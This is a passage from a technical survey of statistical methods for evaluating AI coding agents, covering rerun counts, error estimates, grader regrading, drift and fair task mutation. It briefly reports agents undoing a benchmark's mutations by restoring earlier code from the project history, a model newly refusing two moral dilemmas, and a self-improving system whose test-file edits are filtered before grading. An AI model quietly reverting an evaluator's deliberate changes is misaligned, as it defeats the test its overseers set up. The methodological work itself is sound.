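Zhou and colleagues get similar numbers for LeetCode, where five runs are best if a new verified problem costs 73 to 88 times as much as generating an answer. They also find that an inaccurate cost estimate does little harm. Compared with the best choice, using five runs would widen the confidence interval by only 1.3% if problems were ten times more expensive than assumed, and by 9% if they were ten times cheaper.

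Their main reason for running each problem more than once is therefore to learn b and w, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs to do this. Such a pilot is only a rough guide. When they estimated the ceiling from two runs on half of their problems, the estimate differed from the value from the other half by about 0.25 on average. That is a large error, because the ceiling's median is only 0.34 above its minimum of 1.

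On an existing benchmark, someone else has already paid to create the tasks. The evaluator can run each task once, and after that can spend the remaining budget only on reruns.

### Why pooling all the runs gives the wrong error

Five runs of 100 tasks produce 500 results, but the five results for each task are related because they share that task's difficulty. Treating all 500 as independent draws with the same chance of success, like tosses of one coin, ignores this. The variance would then be the success rate times the failure rate, divided by 500, which is (b + w)/(N × R) in terms of b and w.

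With b = 0.15 and w = 0.05, the pooled standard error is 2.0 points. The correct value is 4.0 points for the population and 1.0 for the fixed set. The pooled figure is too small for the population because five runs of one task provide less information than runs of five different tasks. It is too large for the fixed set because it treats differences in task difficulty as random variation, although they are the same on every rerun.

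Zhou and colleagues found errors of almost exactly this size in their data. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

When the goal is to estimate accuracy on the wider population of questions, pooling repeated runs as if each were a new question understates the margin of error, and more runs make this worse. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula in their paper, but the intervals they report are much wider than it would produce. GPT-4o without search scored 38.2% on 50 FRAMES questions with 64 runs each. Pooling those 3,200 results would give a margin of about 1.7 points either way, but the margin in their table is 11.8 points.

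Correct intervals can also show that a leaderboard's rankings are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the one ranked just below it, allowing for the choice of problems. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, they could not tell at the 95% level which model was better. These included the comparisons among the top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%.

### How many runs it takes to detect an improvement

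Bjarnason and colleagues recommend many more runs than Zhou and colleagues do. They used their 60,000 trajectories to work out how many runs an evaluator needs to tell two agents apart:

runs per agent = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run, and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the conventional 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ.

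The median σ across their configurations was 1.5 points. For a 2-point difference, the part in brackets is 2.80 × 1.5/2 = 2.1, and 2 × 2.1² = 8.82, so each agent needs nine runs. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, since halving the difference quadruples the number. With two agents and 500 tasks, that is 9,000 attempts for 2 points and 36,000 for 1 point.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on σ. The steadiest configuration, with a σ of 0.7 points, needs two runs to detect a 2-point difference. The least steady, with a σ of 1.8 points, needs 13.

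Testing is slow when runs are scarce. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a competition that scores coding agents on 58 hidden tasks and accepts one submission a day. Scores from repeated submissions of unchanged files had a standard deviation of about 1.56 tasks. By the same formula, detecting a gain of two tasks from one agent to another would take about 10 submissions of each, or about 20 days.

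Comparing many agents requires still more runs, because some differences will look large by chance. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compares 78 pairs of configurations, and the strictest correction for that many comparisons raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 4.26. The formula above would then require 2.3 times as many runs.

When several variants are compared, the best one can lead by chance. Nguyen tested five variants of a small coding agent against a baseline, with 96 runs each. Even if none of the variants had been better, the best of the five would have led by 2.4 points on average. Ranking them properly would have taken about 830 runs per variant.

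The two sets of advice differ because they address different questions. Bjarnason and colleagues test whether one agent beats another on the same 500 tasks. Their σ² is w/N, which doesn't include b, so every rerun helps. Zhou and colleagues mainly want to estimate how a model would do on new problems, and b limits how much reruns can improve that estimate. The power formula therefore suits a fixed test suite, while an estimate for new tasks usually improves more with additional tasks than with reruns.

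### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract their results task by task. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends this method, called pairing. The same tasks tend to be hard for both agents, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

If the agents attempted different tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores would be (2b + 2w/R)/N, assuming both have the same b and w. Pairing replaces 2b with d, the variance across tasks of the gap between the two agents' success probabilities:

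variance of the paired difference = (d + 2w/R) / N

If the two agents' probabilities match on every task, d is 0. In the 100-task example, if their probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, 2b is 0.30 but d is only 0.03. The table gives the standard error of the difference for the population, in points.

| Runs per task | Different tasks | Same tasks, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
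| 5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 1.7 |

Pairing reduces the error and makes reruns more useful. It removes most of the differences between tasks, so most of the remaining error comes from chance within tasks, which reruns reduce. For the fixed set, pairing doesn't change the error, because differences between tasks (b) were never part of it.

Wang found across many benchmarks that once models are paired, the error from chance is typically larger than the error from the choice of questions. For two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeated answers. Either one alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

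Even with pairing, reruns cannot reduce the standard error below a limit set by d. Suppose the gap between two agents' success probabilities has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, so that d = 0.04. With 500 tasks, unlimited reruns would still leave a standard error of 0.9 points, and an evaluator could detect a difference of no less than 2.5 points with 80% power. The nine runs that can establish a 2-point gain on those 500 tasks therefore could not reliably establish it for the wider population of tasks.

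*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program inside a game engine, gives every model 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks. Even with pairing, the smallest detectable difference is still 9.2 points for the median pair of models. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,800 tasks in total, if new tasks resembled the existing ones.

The limit is higher still when tasks resemble each other, because the formula treats each task as an independent draw from the population. In Nguyen's experiments, tasks from the same code repository tended to succeed or fail together. One changed agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs on 128 tasks, compared with 97 for the baseline. That gain of 4.1 points was 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from chance between runs, strong evidence that the agents differ on those 128 tasks. But a test that treated the repositories as the sample gave p =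 0.04, above the threshold of 0.025 Nguyen had set in advance, so it did not confirm that the gain extends to other repositories.

### Tasks with no successes

Reruns only reduce error on tasks whose results can change, and benchmarks vary greatly in how many of these they have. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. Over five runs that differed only in the task seed, one agent always got full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks and never did on six. It succeeded in four of the five runs on each of the other two, so w is about 0.008. On AgentLens, Podivilov and colleagues found mixed results on 16 of 32 test points, so w must lie between 0.10 and 0.15. With the task set held fixed, the standard error of one run is therefore about 1.3 percentage points on *cua-speedrun* and about 6 on AgentLens.

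An evaluator can save money by giving more runs to the uncertain tasks. The best number of runs for each task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), a rule called Neyman allocation. In the toy benchmark with probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, ten runs per task give a standard error of 4.6 points for the fixed set. Giving 15 runs to the 0.9 task and 25 to the 0.5 task would reduce it to 3.2 points, provided the evaluator already knew the results of the other two. Each task must still count equally in the final average.

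In practice, nobody knows these probabilities beforehand. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes using part of the budget to estimate them, then dividing the rest among the tasks, with at least one new run for each. The minimum matters because a task with no successes so far may still be solvable.

Nguyen's baseline agent, built on the small model Gemma 4 E4B, ran eight times on each of the 128 tasks and never solved 83 of them. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The baseline agent could easily have a one-in-ten chance of solving some of those 83 tasks.

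When an agent fails all m of its runs on a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). That is 31% for eight runs and 17% for 16. An average over many tasks is easier to estimate. If an agent fails 100 different tasks once each, its average success rate on them is below 3% with the same confidence, though its chance of success on any particular task could be far higher.

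Two changed versions of Nguyen's agent also ran four times each on every one of the 83 unsolved tasks, and between them solved seven tasks at least once. They succeeded in only 10 of 664 runs, and Nguyen concludes that the unchanged agent might also have solved those seven with more attempts. An evaluator needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on a task that an agent solves one time in ten.

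## Regrading saved work to find noise from the grader

When an agent passes a task on one run and fails it on the next, the agent may have written different code, or the environment may have behaved differently, for example because a download timed out. The grader may also have scored equally good work differently because one of its tests depends on timing or an outside website. An ordinary rerun repeats the agent, the environment and the grader together, so the run variance w includes variation from all three.

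The environment's effect can be large. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, under six resource limits. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than under the strictest ones.

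Crashes explain only part of that gap. Tripling the limits removed more than half the errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits then raised the success rate by almost 4 points, although errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that were impossible before. On one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any code.

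### Grading the same patch again

To isolate noise from the grader, an evaluator saves the agent's output, such as a patch, and grades it several times, each time in a fresh container. The agent doesn't run again, so its randomness and problems in its working environment can't make the grades differ. Any differences come from the grader or the machine it runs on.

The evaluator can also regrade with much less processor time to expose tests that depend on speed, and on a second machine to expose grades that depend on conditions that stayed constant on the first. None of these checks will detect a mistake that the grader makes under every condition.

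Regrading saved patches also gives the grader's share of the run variance w. If the grader passes a patch with probability g, the variance of its verdict is g(1 − g). The average of g(1 − g) over the agent's patches is the grader's contribution to w, and the rest comes from the agent and its environment.

Some graders give different verdicts on the same work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened the graders of 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks, partly by running each grader repeatedly on the same solutions. One Terminal-Bench grader gave opposite verdicts on the same test case over 27 valid runs. The researchers excluded only that task for inconsistent verdicts, and excluded 44 others for different defects.

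### 1,929 evaluations from a self-improving agent

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own coding agent and uses test results to compare the versions. The system's public archive holds 6,006 evaluations of 245 agent versions on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The archive also covers two reduced variants of the system, one without self-improvement and one without open-ended exploration.

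Ding and colleagues asked whether noise in grading could have changed two conclusions. The first was that one version of the full system was the best, with 100 of 200 tasks solved against the runner-up's 87. The second was the ranking of the three variants by their best versions, which had solved 100 of 200, 23 of 59 and 14 of 60 tasks. Before collecting the main data, they publicly preregistered their procedure, analysis code and decision rule, and their prediction that neither conclusion would change.

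They regraded 1,929 evaluations of 15 leading versions. Each patch ran three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, always in a new container without network access. The 11,574 runs took about 69 container-hours and made no model calls.

Regrading is valid only if the grader receives the same input as it did originally. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes an agent's edits to test files before grading, so replaying the stored patches unfiltered would have included edits that the original grader never received. Ding and colleagues rebuilt this filter and confirmed that the filtered patches matched the archived ones in size and checksum.

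Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three normal runs, both on the same task from the Python project Sphinx. Restricting the processor changed the majority verdict only for those two. The ranking of versions stayed the same, and the top version's lead shrank from 13 tasks to 12 at most.

These two mixed results give an average grader variance of about 0.0003. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the results of Bjarnason and colleagues imply a w of about 0.06 on the full SWE-bench Verified, roughly 170 times as large. The ratio is rough because the patches came from different agents and Ding and colleagues' tasks came from only three projects, but it suggests that unstable grading causes very little of the run-to-run variation on this benchmark.

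The unchanged conclusions are weaker evidence than they may seem. At least 13 verdicts, all in the right places, would have to change to alter the choice of best version, and at least seven to alter the ranking. Regrading could have reversed a comparison decided by one or two tasks. Ding and colleagues also kept the system's history fixed, so they did not test whether a changed verdict early on would have led it to develop different agents.

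### Verdicts that are stable but different

Far more evaluations gave the same verdict in all six runs but disagreed with the archive. There were 23 of these, on four tasks.

| Evaluations | Archived verdict | Regraded verdict | Explanation | On a second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, on one Astropy task | Fail | Pass | The benchmark had dropped a required test | Still disagreed with the archive |
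| 9, on two Sphinx tasks | Pass | Fail | Required tests fetch a web address, and the replay had no network | Still disagreed with the archive |
| 7, on one Django task | Fail | Pass | Unknown | Agreed with the archive |

The Django task's seven patches passed all 42 runs on the first machine and failed all 42 on the second, where the logs contained database errors like those in the archive. Results from either machine alone would have made the grader look perfectly reliable. Ding and colleagues did not find the cause and do not say which verdict is correct.

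They also regraded the patches on the second machine with newly rebuilt versions of the benchmark's containers. The majority verdict changed for 16 evaluations, or 0.83%. Eight of these, all on Astropy, failed every run in the old containers and passed every run in the new ones. The two sets of containers use different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but the comparison isn't enough to establish that pytest caused the changes. The best version and the ranking stayed the same in both follow-ups.

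An evaluator who only repeated the grading on one machine would have found two unstable evaluations but missed most of the ways the grader's verdict can change.

### What zero failures can rule out

Ding and colleagues also studied a deliberate change to a grader, which was to run it offline. Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, download software libraries when the tests run. Grading offline removes the dependence on outside servers and stops agents' code from fetching the published fix. But a correct patch would fail if it needed a library version that the offline container lacks.

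They took patches that the official grader had accepted and ran each three times with the libraries available, three times offline, and three times offline with the patch's own libraries restored. They hypothesized that offline grading wrongly rejects at least 3% of accepted patches. Offline grading rejected none of the 281 patches they could evaluate, so the hypothesis failed under their preregistered rule.

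However, the offline option changed the set-up only for the 59 patches written in Go. The normal and offline set-ups were identical for the other 222, so they could not have revealed a problem.

Suppose offline grading rejects each Go patch independently with probability p. The chance that all n patches survive is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3%, all 59 patches survive with probability 0.97⁵⁹, or 17%, so a clean result would not be surprising. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula as for an agent that fails every run. For 59 patches it gives 4.95%, so a 3% rejection rate can't be ruled out. The approximation 3/n gives 5.1%.

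| What is counted | n | Upper limit after zero rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Go tasks in the study | 25 | 11.3% |
| Go patches in the study | 59 | 4.95% |
| All Go tasks available for sampling | 91 | 3.24% |
| Independent Go patches needed to rule out 3% | 99 | 2.98% |
| All 281 patches, including the 222 unaffected ones | 281 | 1.06% |

The last row doesn't settle the question, because it counts patches that faced no risk. Running each patch three times doesn't raise n from 59 to 177, because a patch needs the same libraries every time. Patches for the same task may also use the same libraries. Counting tasks instead of patches gives an upper limit of 11.3% on the share of tasks with a rejection, and even testing all 91 available Go tasks would not be enough to rule out a 3% share.

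Another 13 Go patches could not be evaluated. If the offline grader had rejected all of them, the limit for patches would have risen to 27%.

A related policy has wrongly rejected patches. Ding and colleagues tested 11 tasks whose reference solutions change a Go library, supplying only the libraries that each reference solution needs. Every reference solution passed, but six of 15 accepted patches failed, and all six passed once they had the libraries they needed. The researchers picked these tasks to provoke the problem, so the six failures don't show how common it is.

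An attempt to collect more Go patches was inconclusive because one task's reference solution crashed in one of its three normal runs, and the preset rules required all three to pass. The two patch failures in that extension came from the same intermittent crash. Ding and colleagues suggest that future studies run each reference solution several times beforehand and exclude unstable tasks.

### Reruns from one day and results next month

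Ten runs made on the same afternoon share the same model version and the same state of every outside service. They show how much results vary under those conditions, but not how much the conditions will change over time, which is called *drift*.

Hosted models can change while their names stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. Each time, the researchers sent the letter "x" and asked for one token along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes arrive at random at those rates,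 the chance that an endpoint changes at least once within three months is 42% at Fireworks and 18% at Chutes.

The test can detect a single step of additional training, as well as changes in hardware or serving software. Many of the changes it detects may therefore be too small to affect an agent's success rate, which the study did not measure. The test works only on endpoints that return probabilities. For other endpoints, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending prompts at temperature 0 for which the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change which token comes out.

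Some changes do affect behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two moral dilemmas about veterinary care between two rounds of data collection.

Scaffolds also change over time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that did not affect the API. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed this on April 7. Evaluators who ran Claude Code with default settings on March 3 and March 5 would have tested two different configurations under the same model name. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

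Tasks can also break or change after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the reference solution for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 12 had broken or changed because they relied on packages, websites or other outside resources. After they repaired these tasks and 16 others with different defects, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 points, although their ranking stayed much the same. Most of the change in pass rates on the repaired tasks came from correcting unfair tests, so the 12 points don't measure only the effect of changes in outside resources. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar problems, and Laguna's developers stored their own copies of the outside software for seven Terminal-Bench tasks.

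Adding runs on the same day does not reduce the error from that day's conditions. Suppose these conditions shift a score with a standard deviation of 1 point, and runs within a day vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of ten runs on one day then has a standard error of √(1 + 2.25/10), or 1.1 points. Spreading the ten runs evenly over five days lowers it to √(1/5 + 2.25/10), or 0.65 points. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally, and it recommends spreading runs over several days and times of day. This averages over temporary conditions, but it does not show how a new model version next month would affect the score.

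When a score changes after a few months, saved work helps to explain why. The evaluator can regrade the old patches, and if their verdicts have changed, the grader or its machine is at least partly responsible. The evaluator can also regrade the reference solution, and if it used to pass but now fails, the task or its grader has probably broken. If both checks give the same results as before, and the score changed by more than chance can explain, the cause is more likely to be the model, the scaffold or the agent's working environment.

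Terminal-Bench has built a similar distinction into its version numbers since version 4.0. A change in the first number means evaluators must run their agents again, because the tasks or the agents' resources have changed. A change in the second means only the grader has changed, so evaluators can regrade saved work. A change in the third means the old results are still valid.

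## Making mutated tasks that are still fair

Tasks can break by accident, as some Terminal-Bench tasks did when outside resources changed. In a mutation control, the evaluator alters tasks on purpose and can break them in much the same way. If a mutated task no longer has a correct solution, or its grader rejects correct work, every agent will fail it, and the evaluator may mistake the faulty task for a weakness in the agent.

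### What a mutation can change

An evaluator can alter five parts of an agent's task:

| What changes | Example | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | Put the sentences of a bug report in a different order | The agent relies on particular phrasing |
| Surface names and values | Rename the class `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` | The agent relies on familiar names |
| Surrounding code | Add a block that never runs | The agent relies on a familiar layout or gets lost in extra code |
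| Tool and data formats | List the same tools in a different order | The agent relies on how the scaffold presents its tools |
| Injected faults | Make a tool call time out | The agent recovers badly from errors |

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered SWE-bench Verified tasks in the first three ways. One language model rewrote each issue, and a second checked that the new version kept every requirement. To change names, the researchers put a translator between the agent and the code. Where the code contains `QuerySet`, the agent reads `LedgerSuite`, and when the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches for `QuerySet`. The names in the real files stay the same. The researchers also reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near each bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

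Mahmud and colleagues cite an earlier example from mathematics, GSM-Symbolic (2024), which changed the names and numbers in a benchmark's problems but kept their structure. Changing a number usually changes the correct answer, so the evaluator has to update the grader.

*AgentAssay* includes a mutation that reorders the tool list, because some language models favor certain positions in a list even though the order shouldn't matter.

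Injected faults differ from other mutations because they add work. After a timeout, the agent has to recognize the failure and try again, even though the correct solution stays the same. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) scores faults separately from reworded requests and from environment changes that preserve content. Each score is the success rate on the altered tasks divided by the rate on the originals, capped at 1.

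### Mutations that change the problem

A very small edit can turn a task into a different one. In an example from Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. An evaluator could alter this task in several ways:

- Add a note to the invoice that tells the agent to pay B. The correct payee is still A, so the task is the same, although the note may mislead the agent.
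- Change the payee in the trusted record from A to B. Only one field changes, but paying A would now be wrong.
- Disable the usual payment service while an approved backup still works. The task is the same, but the agent needs a different plan.

Shahriyar and colleagues propose checking, before any agent runs, that each mutant is well formed, that the evaluation allows this kind of edit, that the facts defining the task are unchanged, and that an agent can still complete the task.

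When a mutation changes the problem, a lower success rate is no longer evidence that the agent relied on irrelevant features, because the new problem may be harder or the agent may have failed to adapt.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) test how well coding agents adapt to changes. They stop an agent partway through a task, save everything, and continue from that point twice. One continuation proceeds normally, while in the other something relevant changes, such as the requirements or a colleague's code, and they grade the result against the updated requirements. In one Django task, a colleague added a new programming interface, and the agent later removed it while fixing the original bug. The attempt passed all 39 original tests but failed because the colleague's work was gone.

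GPT-6 Astra's success rate in this benchmark fell from 67% on unchanged tasks to 25% on changed ones. The changes altered the tasks themselves, so the drop isn't evidence that the model depended on familiar names or wording.

After some mutations, the agent should no longer complete the request. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs solvable tasks with versions that lack something essential or have conflicting requirements. A grader that still checked for the original result would fail an agent that correctly stopped.

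A benchmark can include both kinds of mutation if it keeps them separate. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, runs its tasks under conditions such as a changed goal or an unreliable skill. Each condition comes in three equivalent versions with different names or descriptions for the objects, robots and skills. Comparing an agent's results across versions of the same condition measures how sensitive it is to language, while comparing results across conditions measures how well it adapts.

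Some mutations fall between the two kinds. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) adds potentially distracting comparisons to reasoning problems as a stress test, and acknowledges that this doesn't strictly preserve the problems' meaning. Evaluators should report results on such mutants separately from those on plain rewordings.

### A tree of 24 versions

In February 2026, Honarvar and colleagues, including researchers at Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute, described Evolve-CTF, a tool that generates mutants of security challenges written in Python. One of its seed tasks, Dynastic, gives the agent a short encryption program and an encrypted message. The program shifts each letter by its position in the message, and the agent has to reverse the shifts to recover the secret string.

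Evolve-CTF can apply up to three steps, in this order:

1. **Renaming.** The tool replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with combinations of programming words or with random strings in various languages.
2. **Insertion.** The tool adds redundant loops, conditionals, functions or comments, or a combination of all four. An inserted loop never runs because its outer condition is always false, but the condition can be complicated enough to hide this. The combined version uses less of each kind, so the program stays about as long as it would with only one.
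3. **Obfuscation.** An outside tool called PyObfuscator renames everything, encrypts the program's text strings and compresses the code. This step comes last because the others can't work on compressed code.

Each step is optional. There are two choices for renaming, six for insertion (none or one of the five kinds) and two for obfuscation, which gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. These form a tree in which each version except the original adds one step to its parent. If an agent does worse on a version than on its parent, and the difference is larger than chance can explain, the added step caused the drop.

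Honarvar and colleagues started from challenges that strong models could already solve, because mutating an unsolvable challenge would reveal little. Of the 38 Python challenges in two public collections, 21 qualified. The researchers dropped five of these because some contained deliberate syntax errors that Evolve-CTF could not process, and others had a faulty reference solution or none that a program could run. The remaining 16 seed tasks produced 384 versions.

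### Random draws from 14 rewrites

The sampler that Mahmud and colleagues published in August 2026 doesn't build the same set of versions for every seed task. It draws each mutant at random from a very large number of possibilities. To make one mutant of a code repair task, it goes through four steps:

1. Draw three of the 14 available transformations.
2. Draw a probability, and include each file with that probability.
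3. In each included file, choose most of the places where a transformation could apply and leave the rest alone.
4. If a transformation inserts decoys, draw the keywords to use in them.

Nine of the transformations rewrite existing code. The example below applies three of them to a small function that calculates the cost of sending a parcel.

Before:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight):
    limit = 20
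    if weight < limit:
        return 5
    else:
        return 9
```

After:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight):
    bound = 20
    if not (bound > weight):
        return 9
    else:
        return 5
```

The first transformation renamed the local variable `limit` to a synonym. The second swapped the two sides of the comparison, and the third negated the condition and exchanged the two branches. A 12-kilogram parcel still costs 5, and a 20-kilogram parcel still costs 9.

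Simplifying `not (bound > weight)` to `bound <= weight` could change the function's result. The two expressions agree for every ordinary number, but Python also has a "not a number" value for undefined results, and any `>` or `<=` comparison with it is false. For that value, the original function returns 9 and the simplified one would return 5.

Large programs contain many traps like this. Swapping the two sides of an addition is safe for numbers but not for text, because "ab" + "cd" differs from "cd" + "ab". Even code that never runs can change a program's behavior, since some programs inspect their own variables and methods. Mahmud and colleagues therefore have the sampler skip any place where it can't establish that a change is safe.

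The other five transformations insert code that has no effect. Two of these create decoys. One adds unused text containing a word an agent might search for, and the other adds a method that looks relevant but does nothing.

### Checking that a mutant is valid

The most direct check is to run the reference solution on the mutant. Evolve-CTF does this for every version it generates, which shows that an agent could still obtain the secret string.

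This check can be wrong in both directions when a task has several possible solutions. Shahriyar and colleagues tried it on 96 altered tasks involving payments, reports, calendars and access rights. The saved solution failed on 32 tasks that were still valid, because the researchers had disabled or renamed the usual route and left a backup. It succeeded on 16 tasks that had changed, because they now accepted an extra recipient. The researchers built equal numbers of each type of case, so these counts show that such errors can happen but not how common they are.

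For code repair, Chen and colleagues used a different check. They kept a reordered or rewritten program only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. This confirms that the mutation neither broke the features covered by tests nor accidentally fixed the bug. It doesn't confirm that an agent can still fix the bug. Running the reference fix would confirm that, but the fix was written for the original lines and may not fit the rewritten ones.

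Mahmud and colleagues ran three test suites to check each transformation, rather than checking every mutant. This takes less work, but one mutant can contain thousands of changes. If a transformation went wrong in one place out of 10,000, a mutant with 2,000 changes would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Many of those errors would not affect the task, but some might.

The test files have to stay the same, so if a mutation renames a function that a test calls by name, the test will fail however good the agent's patch is. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this by renaming only local variables, which tests can't refer to directly. Chen and colleagues can rename functions and files too, because their translator leaves the real code unchanged.

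People can also inspect mutants. Chen and colleagues had reviewers check 100 random samples of each of their four kinds of mutation and confirm that they still described the same task. With no faults in 100 samples, the fault rate could still be as high as 3%, by the formula for zero failures in the previous section. That could matter when the drop in success rate is only one or two percentage points.

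Automatic measures of text similarity are a poor substitute for these checks. Shahriyar and colleagues tested several on mutants of 64 tasks. Depending on the measure, the measures accepted 75% to 100% of the edits that changed the task and rejected 24% to 45% of the misleading notes that left it intact. These errors occur because replacing the payee changes the task but alters far less text than adding a note does.

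### Comparing the same seed tasks

A mutation can only be applied to tasks that contain something for it to change. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) mutated short programs and asked language models to predict their output. The models gave single answers without using tools, so they weren't acting as agents. One mutation turned `for` loops into `while` loops, but only 306 of the benchmark's 800 programs had a loop to convert.

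The language model DeepSeek V3 scored 65.8% on the full benchmark and 58.0% on the 306 converted programs. Guan and colleagues report this as a drop of 7.8 points, but the converted programs all contain loops and may have been harder from the start. If the model had scored 58.0% on the original versions of those 306 programs and 70.6% on the other 494, its overall score would also have been 65.8%, and the mutation would have had no effect.

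To avoid this problem, an evaluator should compare each set of mutants only with the seed tasks they came from.

### Solvable does not mean equally hard

A mutant can pass every validity check and still take much more work than its seed task. Chen and colleagues describe two runs on another Django task, django-11999. With the original names, the agent searched for a familiar Django term, found the faulty code quickly and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it had to explore the project first and took 217 actions to reach the same patch. Their limit was 250 actions, but the second run would have counted as a failure if the limit had been 200.

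These were single runs, so chance may explain part of the gap. However, Honarvar and colleagues found a similar effect on a large scale. Across all their experiments, 97.9% of failures happened because the agent reached its 200,000-token limit, and only 1.1% because it submitted the wrong answer three times. In one failed run on an obfuscated challenge, the agent quickly recognized that the code was compressed, but a syntax error in its decompression script led it to try several wrong approaches. It eventually wrote a working script but ran out of tokens before finishing.

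Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalent versions "differ dramatically in how easily they can be solved." This is most obvious for obfuscation, which would also slow down a human expert. A lower success rate on the obfuscated versions therefore doesn't show that the agent had memorized the originals.

Renaming can also make a task harder. Changing the name of `QuerySet`, a class that handles database queries, to `LedgerSuite` removes a familiar clue and misleadingly suggests accounting. A neutral name such as `Class17` would only remove the clue.

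Chen and colleagues tried to measure the added difficulty by applying all their mutations to 110 tasks created after the release of the model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini. The model couldn't have memorized these tasks, so if the mutations made tasks harder in themselves, its success rate should have fallen on these too. It stayed at 17.27% (19 tasks), although the model took 8% more actions and used 22% more input tokens. The researchers conclude that their mutations mainly remove familiar clues.

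This is a sensible test, but it covers only one model, which had few successes on the original tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes under the same mutations. A similar loss here would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could mask. The extra actions and tokens also suggest that the mutated tasks did require more work.

Text similarity doesn't measure difficulty either. Guan and colleagues compared their mutants with the originals using BLEU, a measure of how much two texts overlap, where 100 means identical. Renaming every variable gave a BLEU score of 43, but accuracy fell by less than two points for seven of the ten models. Replacing numbers with small sums, such as 5 with 7 − 2, changed the text much less (a BLEU score of 70), but accuracy on those mutants was 9 to 25 points lower. Part of that difference may come from which programs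 contained a number to replace, but the mutation also adds arithmetic that the model must get right.

Mutants can also look unnatural, since few programmers would write `not (bound > weight)`. Guan and colleagues deliberately ignored naturalness, partly because there is no accepted way to measure it and partly because a language model had written many of their test programs. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a program's logic. Naturalness matters more when predicting an agent's performance on a company's code, because agents may treat strange-looking code differently.

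### Agents that notice the changes

Mahmud and colleagues found that agents sometimes undid the mutation. In one run, an agent using the model MiniMax M2.5 decided the code looked obfuscated. It checked the project's history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before making its final edits. This turned the mutant back into its seed task, so the run's result contained little information about the mutation.

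Other agents left the changes in place but responded to them. One using Claude Opus 4.5 simplified the altered code as part of its patch, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. Another avoided the altered files and looked for information elsewhere in the project, which took longer. An agent using Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a text string that the sampler had split in two, and submitted a patch that didn't work. In some runs, an agent read altered code several times and never mentioned anything unusual.

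These observations come from 20 runs that the researchers read closely. They chose many of these runs because something unusual had happened, so the sample can't show how often agents notice mutations.

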